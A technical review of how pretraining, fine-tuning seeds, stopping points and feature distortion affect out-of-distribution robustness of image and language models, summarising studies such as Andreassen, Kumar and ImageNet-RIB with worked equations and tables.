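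They suspected that the pretrained models differed in their representations, meaning the internal activations that stand for each city. To test this, they took one of the best models as a teacher and a poor model as a recipient. They trained the recipient further on ordinary pretraining text while penalising the distance between its activations at layer 5 and the teacher's:

L = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

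They kept this penalty on during fine-tuning, and the OOD accuracy of two poor recipients rose from under 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the recipients to copy the teacher's next-token predictions, OOD accuracy stayed at 0.07. The recipients' predictions already matched the teacher's on 81% of next tokens before that training, so there was little left for it to change.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changes the representation and keeps the fine-tuning task the same. But the gain is partial, since OOD accuracy reached 0.90 in a separate version where Yang and Park gave models the true coordinates of every city. It's also not clear what makes a representation good. None of the simple geometric summaries they tried, such as how well one can read off the coordinates, predicted the outcome more than weakly.

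They repeated the distillation test on Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining seeds at each size. The new task used invented people, cities and countries. The training text gave every person's city and every city's country, but it included the question that combines these facts, which country a person lives in, for only 240 of the 400 people. The out-of-distribution test was the same question for the other 160.

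In the 160-million-parameter version, distilling layer 10 of a strong seed into the weakest one raised accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403. Penalising the model for moving away from its own original activations raised it to only 0.256, so most of the gain came from the teacher. In the 410-million-parameter version, which has 24 layers, distillation at layers 20 and 22 clearly beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. At layer 16 the teacher added little. Yang and Park moved to deeper layers after distillation didn't help in an earlier trial at layers 8 and 12.

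### How both accounts can hold

Juneja and colleagues trace the differences to fine-tuning, and Yang and Park trace them mostly to pretraining. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments varied different things. McCoy's BERTs all started from the same weights, so the pretraining seed could not have contributed to their differences. The pretraining seed's larger effect in other experiments doesn't make these fine-tuning differences any smaller.

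D'Amour and colleagues varied both seeds, so we can compare their results with Yang and Park's on the same scale. For each test they report an F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining seeds with the variance between fine-tuning runs of the same seed. If each pretrained model has n fine-tuning runs, the share of the variance due to the pretraining seed is roughly

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

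This formula reproduces Yang and Park's own figures of 74% and 90%, and for the five BERTs it gives much lower ones.

| Test | Pretraining seeds × fine-tuning runs | F | Share due to pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS | 5 × 20 | 4.95 | 16% |
| BERT, negation words added | 5 × 20 | 19.62 | 48% |
| BERT, spelling errors added | 5 × 20 | 25.11 | 55% |
| City world, models picked at random | 43 × 10 | 28.9 | 74% |
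| City world, models picked to cover the range | 7 × 14 | 125 | 90% |

The shares of variation estimated for BERT are rough because there were only five pretraining seeds. On HANS, most of the variation seems to have come from fine-tuning, while on the spelling tests pretraining and fine-tuning contributed about equally. Which seed matters more probably depends on the model and the shift.

Pretraining may determine which solutions are easy to reach, while the fine-tuning seed determines which one a run finds when there are several. Yang and Park's results are consistent with this explanation. Across 14 fine-tuning seeds, one of their best models stayed between 0.34 and 0.45, and one of the worst between 0.05 and 0.10. The models in between were much less stable, and one ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. Similarly, Juneja and colleagues found that runs near the edge of a group switched and runs near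 its centre didn't. Under this explanation, BERT is an in-between case on HANS.

This is a conjecture that fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly. Repeating the barrier measurements for many pretraining seeds could show whether pretrained models that give stable OOD results also have only one basin.

### Limits of the synthetic setup

The city world probably exaggerates the role of pretraining compared with usual fine-tuning. Its OOD test requires a joint map, a capability that most of the pretrained models seem to lack. In a hospital or camera-trap shift, most runs keep most of their accuracy and differ by only a few points. The city-world models also have only six layers, and Yang and Park scored each by its highest OOD accuracy during fine-tuning. A team without OOD labels would not know when to stop to get that accuracy.

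The Pythia experiments are closer to practice, and they show that copying a strong model's deep activations can help a weak one. They don't show that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed in a language model, because the comparison across the ten pretraining seeds used a single fine-tuning seed. The 410-million-parameter results also suggest that a good representation doesn't always lead to good results under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose their teachers by how well they did when a penalty limited changes to their activations during fine-tuning. One teacher scored 0.48 that way but only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, the lowest of the ten seeds, even though its representation was good enough to improve other models.

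## How robustness rises and falls during fine-tuning

One of Yang and Park's Pythia models was a good teacher but did badly after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning can remove something useful the model had before. A score taken at the end of a run can't show when this happens, so researchers have to test checkpoints on shifted data throughout training.

### One run, epoch by epoch

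Andreassen and colleagues tracked the robustness of image models during fine-tuning in 2021. Most of the models were BiT networks in three sizes, pretrained on ImageNet, on ImageNet-21k (a larger collection of 14 million images) or on JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images. They fine-tuned each model on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and, after every epoch, measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on a shifted one, either ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, a similar rebuild of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also did this on CIFAR-10 with six older networks pretrained on ImageNet.

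At each epoch they computed effective robustness, the model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy minus what the line predicts from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. They fitted the lines to results for finished models. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 the fit is

logit(OOD) = 0.9225 × logit(ID) − 0.4896

so an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 68.8% on ImageNet-V2.

The pretrained models followed much the same course. Their effective robustness began near zero, rose along with ID accuracy, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank until, at convergence, the models were roughly on the line. One converged JFT model still had about 1% effective robustness, according to an appendix. The pattern was similar across learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, and with a different loss function.

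Networks that started from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any epoch. The comparison with pretrained networks is cleanest on CIFAR-10, where Andreassen and colleagues trained all six older architectures from both random and pretrained weights. On ImageNet, the comparison rests on a single run from random weights. That run trained the whole network, whereas the pretrained BiT models used linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on top of frozen features.

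The BiT features were frozen, so a change in features can't explain why those models lost their effective robustness between the peak and the end. On CIFAR-10, the older networks had about the same effective robustness whether training updated every layer or only the last one, though updating every layer gave higher final accuracy.

How much effective robustness survives also depends on the shift. Andreassen and colleagues evaluated one fine-tuned JFT model on three shifted versions of ImageNet. Its effective robustness disappeared on ImageNet-V2 but stayed above zero on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. The model's accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R stopped rising at around 60%, and they could not explain why the results differed between datasets.

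Near the peak, the models also classified different images correctly than ordinary models did. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. A JFT model whose fine-tuning was stopped at its peak got 237 of those images right, about 10% of them, spread over 198 classes. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 by hand and saw no pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the model's correct and incorrect predictions had become much more like those of the ordinary models.

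### What raised the peak

Larger networks generally had higher peaks, as did networks pretrained on larger and more varied data. Among networks of the same size, peaks were usually highest with JFT pretraining, followed by ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. The smallest network was an exception to both trends, as its ImageNet version had a higher peak than both its JFT version and larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues had not done the pretraining themselves and couldn't explain the exception.

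They partly separated the effect of size from that of variety by using models pretrained on random fractions of JFT. The peak grew with the fraction up to about 32 million images and then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because every model was pretrained for the same number of steps, too few for the largest sets to have their full effect.

Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a peak robustness about one point lower if they were also fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet before CIFAR-10. A team that downloads an already fine-tuned model may therefore start with less robustness than the original pretrained model had.

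Effective robustness also depended on which examples were in the fine-tuning set. For CIFAR-10, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest images, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 chosen at random, with 500 per class in each set. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness and the easiest gave the lowest. The same happened when training started from random weights, so the effect isn't only due to preserving what the model learned in pretraining. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10.1 contains more difficult images than CIFAR-10, so the hard subset resembles it more closely. They ran each setting only once, and the models trained on the hardest images ended with lower ID accuracy.

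None of the methods tested preserved the peak in effective robustness. Switching to hard examples late in fine-tuning raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy. Another method mixed ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 training to stop the model from forgetting its pretraining data. Without this, a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the model still had 63% on ImageNet at the end but lost its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, so remembering the pretraining task evidently isn't enough to stay robust on the new one.

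### How much of the curve is arithmetic

Effective robustness can rise and fall without any change in the model's robustness. Andreassen and colleagues point out in an appendix that part of the peak comes from the shape of the line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. If a model loses no accuracy under the shift, its effective robustness is the whole gap between its ID accuracy and the line. On ImageNet-V2, that gap is small at low ID accuracy, large at middling accuracy and small again at high accuracy.

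The table uses their fitted line. The last column shows the effective robustness of a hypothetical model that always closes a quarter of the gap.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Gap (points) | A quarter of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 29.7% | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 68.8% | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7 | 1.9 |

This imaginary model appears to gain robustness until it reaches about 60% ID accuracy and then lose it, although it closes the same share of the gap throughout. When Andreassen and colleagues divided the effective robustness of their real models by the gap, the peak disappeared, leaving a mostly steady, slow decline. So the decline is real, but much of the earlier rise comes from the scale. The peak is a poor signal for when to stop fine-tuning because it depends partly on where a model is on the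 line.

### When OOD accuracy falls as well

Throughout this decline, the OOD accuracy of Andreassen's models kept rising. A little algebra shows when that has to stop. By definition, with β the line and ρ the effective robustness,

acc_out = β(acc_in) + ρ

so for a small change during training

Δacc_out ≈ β′(acc_in) × Δacc_in + Δρ

where β′ is the slope of the line in ordinary percentages. For the ImageNet-V2 fit,

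β′(x) = 0.9225 × β(x)(1 − β(x)) / ( x(1 − x) )

At 85% ID accuracy, the line gives 75.2% OOD accuracy and has a slope of 1.35. A run that gains one point of ID accuracy there therefore loses OOD accuracy only if its effective robustness drops by more than 1.35 points. Andreassen's models lost less effective robustness than that for each point of ID accuracy they gained.

When ID accuracy flattens out, the first term shrinks towards zero, and any further loss of effective robustness directly lowers OOD accuracy. The risk is greatest in a long run whose validation accuracy is still rising by tenths of a point, because selecting by validation accuracy would favour the latest checkpoint, which might be well past the best one for shifted data.

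Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, describe this pattern in medical imaging. They trained a network to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter of the usual measurements, and after each of 60 epochs they tested it on other brain scans and on knee scans. Both kinds of reconstruction improved at first. After epoch 15 the knee images got worse, while the brain images kept improving slightly. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting. Ordinary overfitting eventually lowers ID performance too, so it can be detected with an ID validation set, but this decline could not.

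Lin and Heckel saw the same thing on another shift, with two other architectures and other optimizers. Their remedy was to stop training once the ID gains became marginal. They studied image reconstruction, not classification, so their results are little guide to how many points of accuracy a classifier might lose. Their networks also weren't fine-tuned, so the robustness lost after epoch 15 had been learned in the first 15 epochs, not inherited from pretraining.

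### Larger pretraining sets and larger losses

The most striking falls in OOD accuracy during fine-tuning come from ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), which Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted photos and ImageNet-V2. The researchers fine-tune a model on each version separately and test it on the other seven.

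The score for fine-tuning on set i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

RI_i = (1/7) × Σ [ A_i(j) − A_pre(j) ], summed over the seven sets j other than i

A_pre(j) is the model's accuracy on set j before fine-tuning, and A_i(j) is its accuracy afterwards. The score doesn't use a fitted line, so a negative value means that raw accuracy on shifted data has dropped.

The study compared vision transformers (a common type of image network) that differed in their pretraining. Some had learned from labelled images, and others were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions and train on much larger datasets, up to the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B. Nearly all the models then trained on ordinary ImageNet before the benchmark began, so that they shared the same classes. Each benchmark run lasted ten epochs.

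Before that fine-tuning, models pretrained on more data did better. Averaged over the eight sets, the LAION-2B model scored 61.5%, and OpenAI's CLIP model, pretrained on 400 million images, scored 60.6%. The best model pretrained on labelled data, which used ImageNet-21k, scored 57.8%, and one trained only on ImageNet scored 42.7%.

After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B and OpenAI models lost so much accuracy on the shifted sets that they ended up below models with smaller pretraining sets. The loss in CLIP models grew with the size of the pretraining set, and Hwang and colleagues saw it with 400 million LAION images but not with 100 million. The models pretrained on labelled images didn't have such large losses. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the ImageNet-only model by 1.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 4.0 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A (photos chosen because they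 fool classifiers) to a gain of 5.9 after fine-tuning on corrupted images.

The LAION-2B model's higher starting point could explain why it loses more robustness, but not why it ends up below models that started lower. The benchmark is a harsh test, though, because the fine-tuning sets are small and often unusual, and a model fine-tuned on cartoons is then tested on photographs. The result is better evidence about adapting a big model to a small, narrow dataset than about fine-tuning in general. Hwang and colleagues also cite Ramanujan and colleagues, who found in 2023 that more pretraining data improved robustness on the WILDS datasets.

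### Runs where OOD accuracy holds or keeps rising

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found much less cause for concern. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k in seven ways, ranging from linear probing to training every weight and including several methods that adjust only a small number of parameters. They used DomainNet for the OOD tests, which has the same classes in six visual styles such as clip art, infographics and quick drawings. They trained on one style and tested on the others, testing every 200 steps at first and less often later.

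OOD accuracy rose early in each run and then levelled off below ID accuracy. Both accuracies fell slightly after convergence, which Li and colleagues attributed to ordinary overfitting. They concluded that OOD robustness closely tracks accuracy, with no trade-off between the two.

The same experiments did find a trade-off for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered very slightly to fool the model. On Caltech256, an object-recognition dataset, accuracy on these images peaked at around 25% after 400 steps and then fell to around 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. The experiments can therefore detect a large rise and fall, although they measured adversarial accuracy more often than OOD accuracy.

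Training every weight gave the best OOD results, with an average peak of 73%, and linear probing gave the worst, with 61%. These averages use each run's highest value at any checkpoint, so a team without OOD labels should expect somewhat lower results.

OOD accuracy can also keep improving after ID accuracy has stopped. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. One of their datasets has photos of five household objects under five kinds of lighting. The training set includes every object and every kind of lighting, but only some of the 25 combinations, and the OOD test uses the rest. In many cases, accuracy on these new combinations rose slowly and consistently long after validation accuracy had levelled off. They therefore recommend training well past that point, which they call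 late stopping.

Late stopping is the opposite of what Lin and Heckel advise. In both experiments, validation accuracy was nearly flat when the OOD result began to change, so a team that saw only the validation curve couldn't tell which situation it was in.

### Comparing checkpoints at equal ID accuracy

If ID and OOD accuracy both change during training, the result of comparing two methods can depend on when each run stops. Ponnock encountered this in his August 2026 study of attention transfer. He compared fine-tuned networks that inherit all of a pretrained teacher's weights with students that start from random weights and learn the task while copying the teacher's attention maps. He used small vision transformers and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with three seeds per method. He measured robustness as the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, averaged over four shifted versions of ImageNet.

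An automatic rule stopped each run after 25 epochs without a gain of at least 0.1 points in validation accuracy. It stopped the three students at epochs 145, 220 and 290, although their accuracy curves were nearly identical. At epoch 144 the second student had 82.9% accuracy, within noise of the first student's final 82.5%. Validation accuracy jumps by about 0.4 points from one check to the next, and this noise determined when each run went 25 epochs without a sufficient gain.

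The fine-tuned networks looked clearly more robust at these stopping points. When Ponnock reran the students to epoch 300 without the stopping rule, most of the difference went away. The completed students differed from the fine-tuned networks by at most 1.1 points, and he had decided in advance to count only gaps above one point.

Students cut off early were also less accurate on ID data, so the comparison at the stopping points mixes robustness with general skill. A matched-accuracy comparison takes the difference in skill out:

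1. Save checkpoints throughout both runs (Ponnock kept one every five epochs).
2. Choose a level of ID accuracy that both runs pass through.
3. From each run, take the checkpoint whose validation accuracy is closest to that level, and reject the pair if either is too far off.
4. Compare the two checkpoints on the shifted data.

The table shows the fine-tuned network's lead in each comparison, in points of the ratio. A negative number means that the student did better.

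| Seed | At the stopping points | With the student's schedule completed | At equal ID accuracy, lower level | At equal ID accuracy, highest shared level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 (at 82.5%) | 0.4 (at 88.5%) |
| Second | 3.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 (at 86.2%) | −0.3 (at 87.9%) |
| Third | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 (at 88.1%) | 0.5 (at 88.3%) |

At the highest shared level, the two methods are nearly tied. At lower levels the sign of the difference varies, so Ponnock declined to sum it up in one number. He found that three students differing only in seed all had about 82.5% ID accuracy, but their ratios ranged from 43.7% to 48.0%. In a matched comparison based on one pair of runs, this four-point spread could easily look like a difference between methods.

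Two checkpoints with equal ID accuracy can also be at different stages of training. Ponnock had two fine-tuning runs with the same seed, one planned for 100 epochs and one for 200. The first finished at 87.2% ID accuracy. The second reached 87.1% at epoch 129, when its learning rate was still well above its final value. The unfinished run's ratio was 2.0 points higher. This is a single pair, but it fits the pattern in Andreassen's curves, where a pretrained model partway through fine-tuning does better under shift than a finished one with the same ID accuracy.

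ID accuracy differs at the stopping points, so the choice between the ratio and the distance from the line matters a lot there. Ponnock recalculated the leads at those points as distances from a fitted line, using three choices of baseline models. For two of the three seeds, the student was then more robust than the fine-tuned network under all three choices. Whether fine-tuning looked more robust therefore depended on both when the runs stopped and how he measured robustness.

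### Where the results disagree

| Study | What they trained | OOD accuracy late in training | Distance from the line late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Rises | Shrinks |
| Li and colleagues | A pretrained classifier, fine-tuned in seven ways | Levels off, then dips slightly | Not measured |
| Hwang and colleagues | CLIP models on small shifted datasets | Ends far below its starting value | Main results use raw accuracy |
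| Lin and Heckel | MRI reconstruction networks | Falls | Must shrink, as ID quality still rises |
| Sakai and colleagues | Classifiers tested on new combinations | Rises | Must grow, as ID accuracy is flat |
| Ponnock | Students that copy attention maps | Rises | Shrinks, in a rough check |

Some of these disagreements are only about measurement. Li and colleagues and Andreassen and colleagues seem to disagree, but Li and colleagues never fitted a line. If OOD accuracy levels off while ID accuracy still rises slightly, effective robustness is falling, so their runs may have followed the same course as Andreassen's. The two conclusions about Ponnock's students also differ only because of the measure used, since the students' raw OOD accuracy rose the longer they trained.

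Studies still disagree when they all use raw OOD accuracy, probably in part because their models were pretrained differently. Andreassen's BiT models and Li's transformer were pretrained on labelled images, and the ImageNet-RIB models pretrained that way didn't collapse. The CLIP models pretrained on 400 million or more captioned images did collapse, but the one pretrained on 100 million did not, so the size of the pretraining set seems to matter as well as its kind. Linear probing gave Hwang and colleagues their best results for the LAION-2B model but was the worst method in Li's experiments, so advice about how much of a network to train doesn't transfer easily between the two kinds of pretrained model.

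Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since Lin and Heckel's networks got worse on shifted data without any. The training data and the kind of shift also matter. Sakai's training set contained every object and every type of lighting, so longer training could plausibly teach the network to treat the two separately, which is what the new combinations require. A set of brain scans contains no knees, so there is no reason to expect that fitting it more closely would improve results on knee scans. The small datasets in ImageNet-RIB may be limited in a similar way, compared with the broader ImageNet data in Andreassen's runs. None of these experiments varied both the pretraining and the breadth of the fine-tuning data together while following every checkpoint, so we can only guess how much each contributes. They also all used images, and text models may behave differently.

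## Why fine-tuning can damage what pretraining learned

The last layer of a classifier, usually called the head, scores each class using the features that the layers below it compute from the input. A new task mostly has new classes, so a team that fine-tunes a pretrained network usually swaps its head for a new one with random weights and then trains the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argued that the random head helps explain why fine-tuned models do badly on shifted data. They call the effect feature distortion, and it works like this:

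1. The new head gives wrong answers at first, however good the features are.
2. Training reduces these errors by changing the head and the features at the same time. The gradients come only from the training examples, so they change how the network handles the kinds of variation found in those examples and leave its handling of other variation alone.
3. The head ends up fitting the changed features. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs contain variation that was missing from the training data, so their features have changed less, and the head no longer fits them.

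Held-out in-distribution (ID) data vary in the same ways as the training data, so validation accuracy doesn't reveal the mismatch.

### A model with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show the effect. It has two inputs, one feature and one head weight v:

prediction = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found b = (1, 1). The feature then equals the correct answer, so the ideal head is v = 1. But x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data, so the training loss depends only on v and b₁. If x₁² averages 1, the loss is (vb₁ − 1)².

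Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights as follows:

dv/dt = −2b₁(vb₁ − 1)

db₁/dt = −2v(vb₁ − 1)

db₂/dt = 0

If we multiply the equation for v by v and the equation for b₁ by b₁, the right-hand sides are the same. So v² and b₁² change at the same rate, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and these two conditions determine the final weights. When v starts at 0, v² − b₁² is −1, and substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.79. When v starts at 3, the equation is v⁴ − 8v² − 1 = 0, and v ≈ 2.85.

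| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0), truth 1 | Prediction for (0, 1), truth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 (after linear probing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |

All five runs fit the training data exactly and would get a perfect score on any validation set where x₂ is 0. They differ only in the starting value of the head, which depends on the seed, so this is a small example of an underspecified pipeline.

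Linear probing avoids the problem here because it keeps b at (1, 1) and trains only v, which has to reach 1 to fit the data. Stopping fine-tuning early would not help. In one run v rises steadily from 0 to 0.79, and in the other it falls steadily from 3 to 2.85, so each run is closest to the right answer on x₂ at the end of training.

The same thing can happen in classification. Suppose the task is to decide whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. The run that started at v = 3 computes x₁ + 2.85x₂, which labels every training example correctly but gives the wrong label to (1, −0.5).

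### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks of the form f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns d inputs into k features and the vector v is the head. They make these assumptions:

- The truth has the same form, with an ideal head v* and ideal features B*. Together they put weights w* = B*ᵀv* on the inputs.
- The pretrained features B₀ are within a distance ε of the ideal ones, ignoring rotations.
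- The training examples span only m of the d input directions, with m < d − k. Typical sizes might be 10,000 inputs, 100 features and 5,000 training directions.
- The shifted data vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- Training minimises squared error by gradient flow, and the head starts at zero or at random values.

Under these assumptions, the OOD error of fine-tuning satisfies, at every moment of training,

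√L_ood ≥ √σ_min × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ_min is the smallest mean square of the shifted data along any direction. The angle θ is between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features lies within the training directions. The term φ measures the error of the initial head. It is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| and is zero for a perfect head.

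We can apply the bound to the two-input model. The theorem requires features of length one, so we rescale b to (0.71, 0.71) and let the true function be 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. We also add a third input with no effect to satisfy the condition on m. If the head starts at 0 and the shifted inputs are independent with variance 1, the bound is 0.71 × 1/4, or about 0.18. Solving for the final weights as before gives an actual error of 0.21.

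The proof relies on the same coupling as the example. Features for the missing directions never change, so low error there requires the head to get close to v*. But training preserves the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ, so the head and the features can only change together. If the head moves to v*, the features for the training directions change so much that the model makes errors in those directions instead.

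Because ε is subtracted, the bound becomes trivial when the pretrained features are poor. Kumar and colleagues also showed that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. But if the features are at all imperfect, fine-tuning almost surely has the lower ID error, because it can correct them for the training directions and linear probing can't. A team choosing between the two by validation accuracy would then pick fine-tuning.

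### Linear probing before fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues propose fitting the head with the features frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network. This method, LP-FT, was already a known heuristic, but nobody had used it to improve OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning then starts with a head that already suits the features, so it needs to change them less.

In the two-input model, linear probing already reaches zero training error, so fine-tuning afterward changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for their general linear setting when the pretrained features are perfect. They call this a first-cut result because perfect features make fine-tuning unnecessary. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice.

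Imperfect features can even reverse the ranking of linear probing and fine-tuning. Suppose pretraining found b = (0.8, 1). Linear probing then gives v = 1.25 and predicts 1.25 on the input (0, 1). A second stage of fine-tuning wouldn't correct this, because the model already fits the training data. Fine-tuning from v = 0 predicts 0.85, which is closer to the true value of 1 because the error in the pretrained feature and the distortion from fine-tuning partly cancel.

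### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT on ten distribution shifts. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for the other datasets. For each dataset, they chose a model pretrained on similar images. They selected learning rates and stopping points by ID validation accuracy and, except on ImageNet, averaged three runs of each setting.

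Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT, in that order.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another set of object photos | 97.3 / 91.8 / 97.5 | 82.4 / 85.1 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 91.8 / 97.5 | 92.3 / 82.7 / 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of the same 30 categories | 93.6 / 90.6 / 93.7 | 60.7 / 63.2 / 62.3 |
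| Living-17 | New subtypes of the same 17 animals | 97.1 / 96.5 / 97.8 | 77.8 / 82.2 / 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photos, paintings and clip art | 84.5 / 89.4 / 91.6 | 55.5 / 79.7 / 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 49.1 / 51.8 | 32.0 / 36.6 / 36.8 |
| ImageNet | Average of four shifted versions | 81.7 / 79.7 / 81.7 | 48.1 / 58.1 / about 60.6 |
| Average | Six ID sets, ten OOD sets | 85.1 / 82.9 / 85.7 | 59.3 / 66.2 / 68.9 |

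In Living-17, for example, the training images for the class "bear" show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears.

Fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing on five of the six datasets but lower OOD accuracy on eight of the ten shifts. A team choosing between the two methods by ID accuracy would have picked the model with lower OOD accuracy on seven of the ten shifts. Linear probing's average OOD lead of seven points comes largely from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it was 18 to 24 points ahead. Its median lead is 4.5 points.

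LP-FT and fine-tuning are harder to tell apart on ID data. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints where both methods had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, LP-FT scored 90.2% and fine-tuning scored 81.8%. On the satellite images, a team choosing by validation accuracy would pick plain fine-tuning, which was 4.8 points worse than LP-FT in Africa and Europe.

LP-FT does not always beat linear probing under shift. On Entity-30 it scored 0.9 points lower, a difference within the error bars. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with two CLIP models, linear probing beat LP-FT by about 1.5 points with both. With the CLIP ResNet-50, fine-tuning and linear probing both scored 94.7% on ID data, but on the new animals fine-tuning scored 67.3% and linear probing scored 78.6%.

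If random heads cause much of the variation between seeds, LP-FT should also reduce that variation. The 90% confidence interval for OOD accuracy was narrower with LP-FT than with fine-tuning on DomainNet (±0.9 points versus ±2.2) and on the satellite images (±1.3 versus ±3.5), but wider on Entity-30 (±0.9 versus ±0.2). With only three runs per method, none of these intervals is reliable.

### When fine-tuning wins

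Fine-tuning beat linear probing by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2. Both datasets closely replicate the original test sets and contain little variation that the training data lacked, so the advantage of adapting the features carries over to them.

Fine-tuning also outperforms linear probing when the pretrained features are weak. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a checkpoint from an older pretraining method that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning scored 96% ID and 71% OOD, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing.

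This condition may explain why linear probing was the worst method in Li's DomainNet experiments but did far better than fine-tuning in Kumar's. Li's model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and Kumar's was a CLIP model. Kumar and colleagues had warned that ImageNet pretraining alone gives poor features for DomainNet, so fine-tuning might do better. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing only the pretraining.

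It's hard to tell in advance whether features are good. Kumar and colleagues suggest that good features should at least let linear probing reach reasonable in-distribution accuracy. On the satellite images it reached only 49.1%, and they suspected that the features were poor. Linear probing still had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than fine-tuning.

The satellite images are also an exception to the claim that fine-tuning is worse throughout training. To test that claim, Kumar and colleagues used OOD data to choose each method's settings and stopping point. Linear probing was still more accurate on average, at 67.1% to fine-tuning's 61.3%. On the satellite images, however, this selection raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 32.0% to 40.2%, above linear probing's 37.1%.

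### How far real features move

The theorem covers linear networks, so we need separate evidence that the same thing happens in deep ones. Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance that each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved ID features by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets, with the exception of fine-tuning on the satellite images.

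Fitting the head first cut the movement by a factor of about 17, which is good evidence that the random head causes most of it. The evidence for the rest of the explanation is weaker. In the linear model, features for the missing directions don't move at all, but in the real network the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. Animals of an unfamiliar species still have fur, legs and grass around them, so training on other animals changes the network's features for them too.

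The pattern is the opposite in models that work on arrangements of atoms. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning shifted OOD representations by 6.54 and ID representations by 3.75, measured in Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other). Multi-task fine-tuning reduced these shifts to 1.97 and 1.49. Large changes to the features may well be harmful here too, but the OOD features changed more than the ID features, whereas step 3 requires them to change less.

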